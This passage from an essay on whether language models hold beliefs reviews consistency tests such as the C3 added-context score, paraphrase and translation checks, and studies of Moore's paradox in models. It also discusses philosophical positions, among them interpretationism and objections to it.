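In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) add an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before a question and leave the question itself unchanged. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they add that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They collect 30 answers to each question without added context and 30 with various added sentences. Their score, C3, is 1 minus a normalized distance between the two sets of answers.

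The evaluation covered 16 models and six benchmarks and measured how well C3 separated right answers from wrong ones. The figures below give the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Benchmark | Added context (C3) | Identical question repeated | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 |
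| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| School statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 |

C3 did best on each of these, though on statistics no method was much better than guessing. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrases do worse because rewording a question sometimes changes its meaning. Added context leaves the question itself unchanged, which is also its main advantage over translation, where someone has to check whether "most" has become "many".

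However, predicting correctness is a different task from detecting belief. A model with a firm false belief should give the same wrong answer whatever sentence comes first. Wu and colleagues call such cases "biased" and found a cluster of them in the statistics questions. These cases count against C3 as a sign of truth, but they may be the most informative results for a researcher studying belief.

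C3 can also be high without any belief. Because it compares two distributions of answers, a model that answers yes half the time both with and without the added sentence will get a perfect score, apart from sampling error. C3 should therefore appear alongside the same-question baseline.

Translating a question is a stricter test than adding a sentence to it, because translation replaces nearly every word. An added sentence leaves the original question intact, so a model can repeat an answer it has memorized for that exact wording. The model can also answer from its English training text alone, and the test would not show whether its German training text supports a different answer.

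*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as a line of reasoning adds relevant context. It uses multiple-choice questions on which every option is acceptable, so a model can't appear consistent just by being good at the task. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also led to more logical failures. Questions of this kind would also suit the translation test, where accuracy inflates agreement between languages.

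### Asserting and believing

All of these tests except the internal probes rely on what a model outputs, and someone can say a thing without believing it. For example, an actor who plays the same role in London and Berlin will make the same claims in both cities, whether or not he believes them.

Philosophers often examine the link between assertion and belief through a puzzle that G. E. Moore described in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without people knowing it, but it is absurd to assert because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the words "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet before adding the rest.

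In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested whether language models understand this (*Assertion and Belief*, 2026). They gave 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, sentences built from 200 simple claims and attributed to a speaker called Robin. Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than plain contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences did not make them more acceptable. When Robin was reading the claim from a worksheet, acceptance of Moore's sentences rose by 53 percentage points for models that reasoned first and by 40 for those that did not, compared with 6 and 15 points for ordinary sentences.

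The researchers then looked for the source of these judgements. They described 12 situations and asked each model what Robin might say in them. In one type of situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still doesn't believe it. Most models predicted that she would follow her belief instead of her evidence and say that the walkway isn't safe, and that she would not use Moore's sentence. But when the researchers presented Moore's sentence and asked which situation Robin might be in, many of the same models chose this type of situation.

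Mismatches of this kind occurred in 27% to 58% of the possible cases with reasoning switched on, depending on the model family, compared with 2% to 34% without it. The written reasoning suggests an explanation, since the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and were applying a remembered rule, not working out what Robin must believe. Written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to how a model reaches its answer, but the mismatches also support this conclusion.

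The study, which was in English only and concerned Robin's beliefs, shows that a model can give the right judgements about belief, across many wordings, without reasoning from what the speaker believes. It does not show that models assert things they don't believe, but a model that says "I believe Canberra is the capital" may likewise have only learned when people use that phrase. Asking "Do you really believe that?" in both languages would therefore add little to the translation test. It would be more useful to ask the model to act on its answer, for example by planning a visit to the Australian parliament.

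### Whether predictable behaviour is enough

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models believe anything. We can easily predict what a thermostat will do by supposing that it believes the room is cold and wants to warm it, but few people would say it has beliefs. Some sceptics add that a language model only predicts sequences of words, so whatever it appears to know is a by-product.

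Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its way of reaching that goal. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and they came to track the truth because doing so helped. A model might also track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. The reply shows that belief is possible in such a system. But Hofweber and colleagues hold that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. The reply does not fully answer them, because a state can track the truth while its standard remains good prediction.

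Interpretationists give a bolder answer. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. On this view, the sceptic is wrong to look for a further fact about belief. The thermostat poses little difficulty, because a description of its switch predicts everything it does and attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. Nobody has a comparably simple description of a large language model, and a degree of belief predicted the strongest models' decisions even in fields that were not used to fit the formula.

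The definition is open to dispute, partly because "well enough" has no agreed threshold. The definition also requires desires, which Smolin and Wilder's prompts often supplied by stating the consequences of each mistake. A gigantic table that listed a sensible reply to every possible prompt would be as predictable as any believer, but many people would deny that it believes anything. An interpretationist can accept that the table has beliefs or add a condition about internal processes. Herrmann and Levinstein have a more practical reason to examine a model's internal states. They grant that many theories of belief don't require internal representations, but think that a model's behaviour provides too little evidence, whereas researchers can inspect its hidden states completely.

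For an interpretationist, whether a model has one belief or a separate one for each language is also a question about prediction. A researcher could estimate a model's degree of belief from its English answers and use that estimate to predict its decisions in German. If the predictions were as good as those based on its German answers, the researcher would have no reason to suppose a second belief. If they were clearly worse, and the model's decisions in each language were predictable from its answers in that language, two beliefs would be the better hypothesis.
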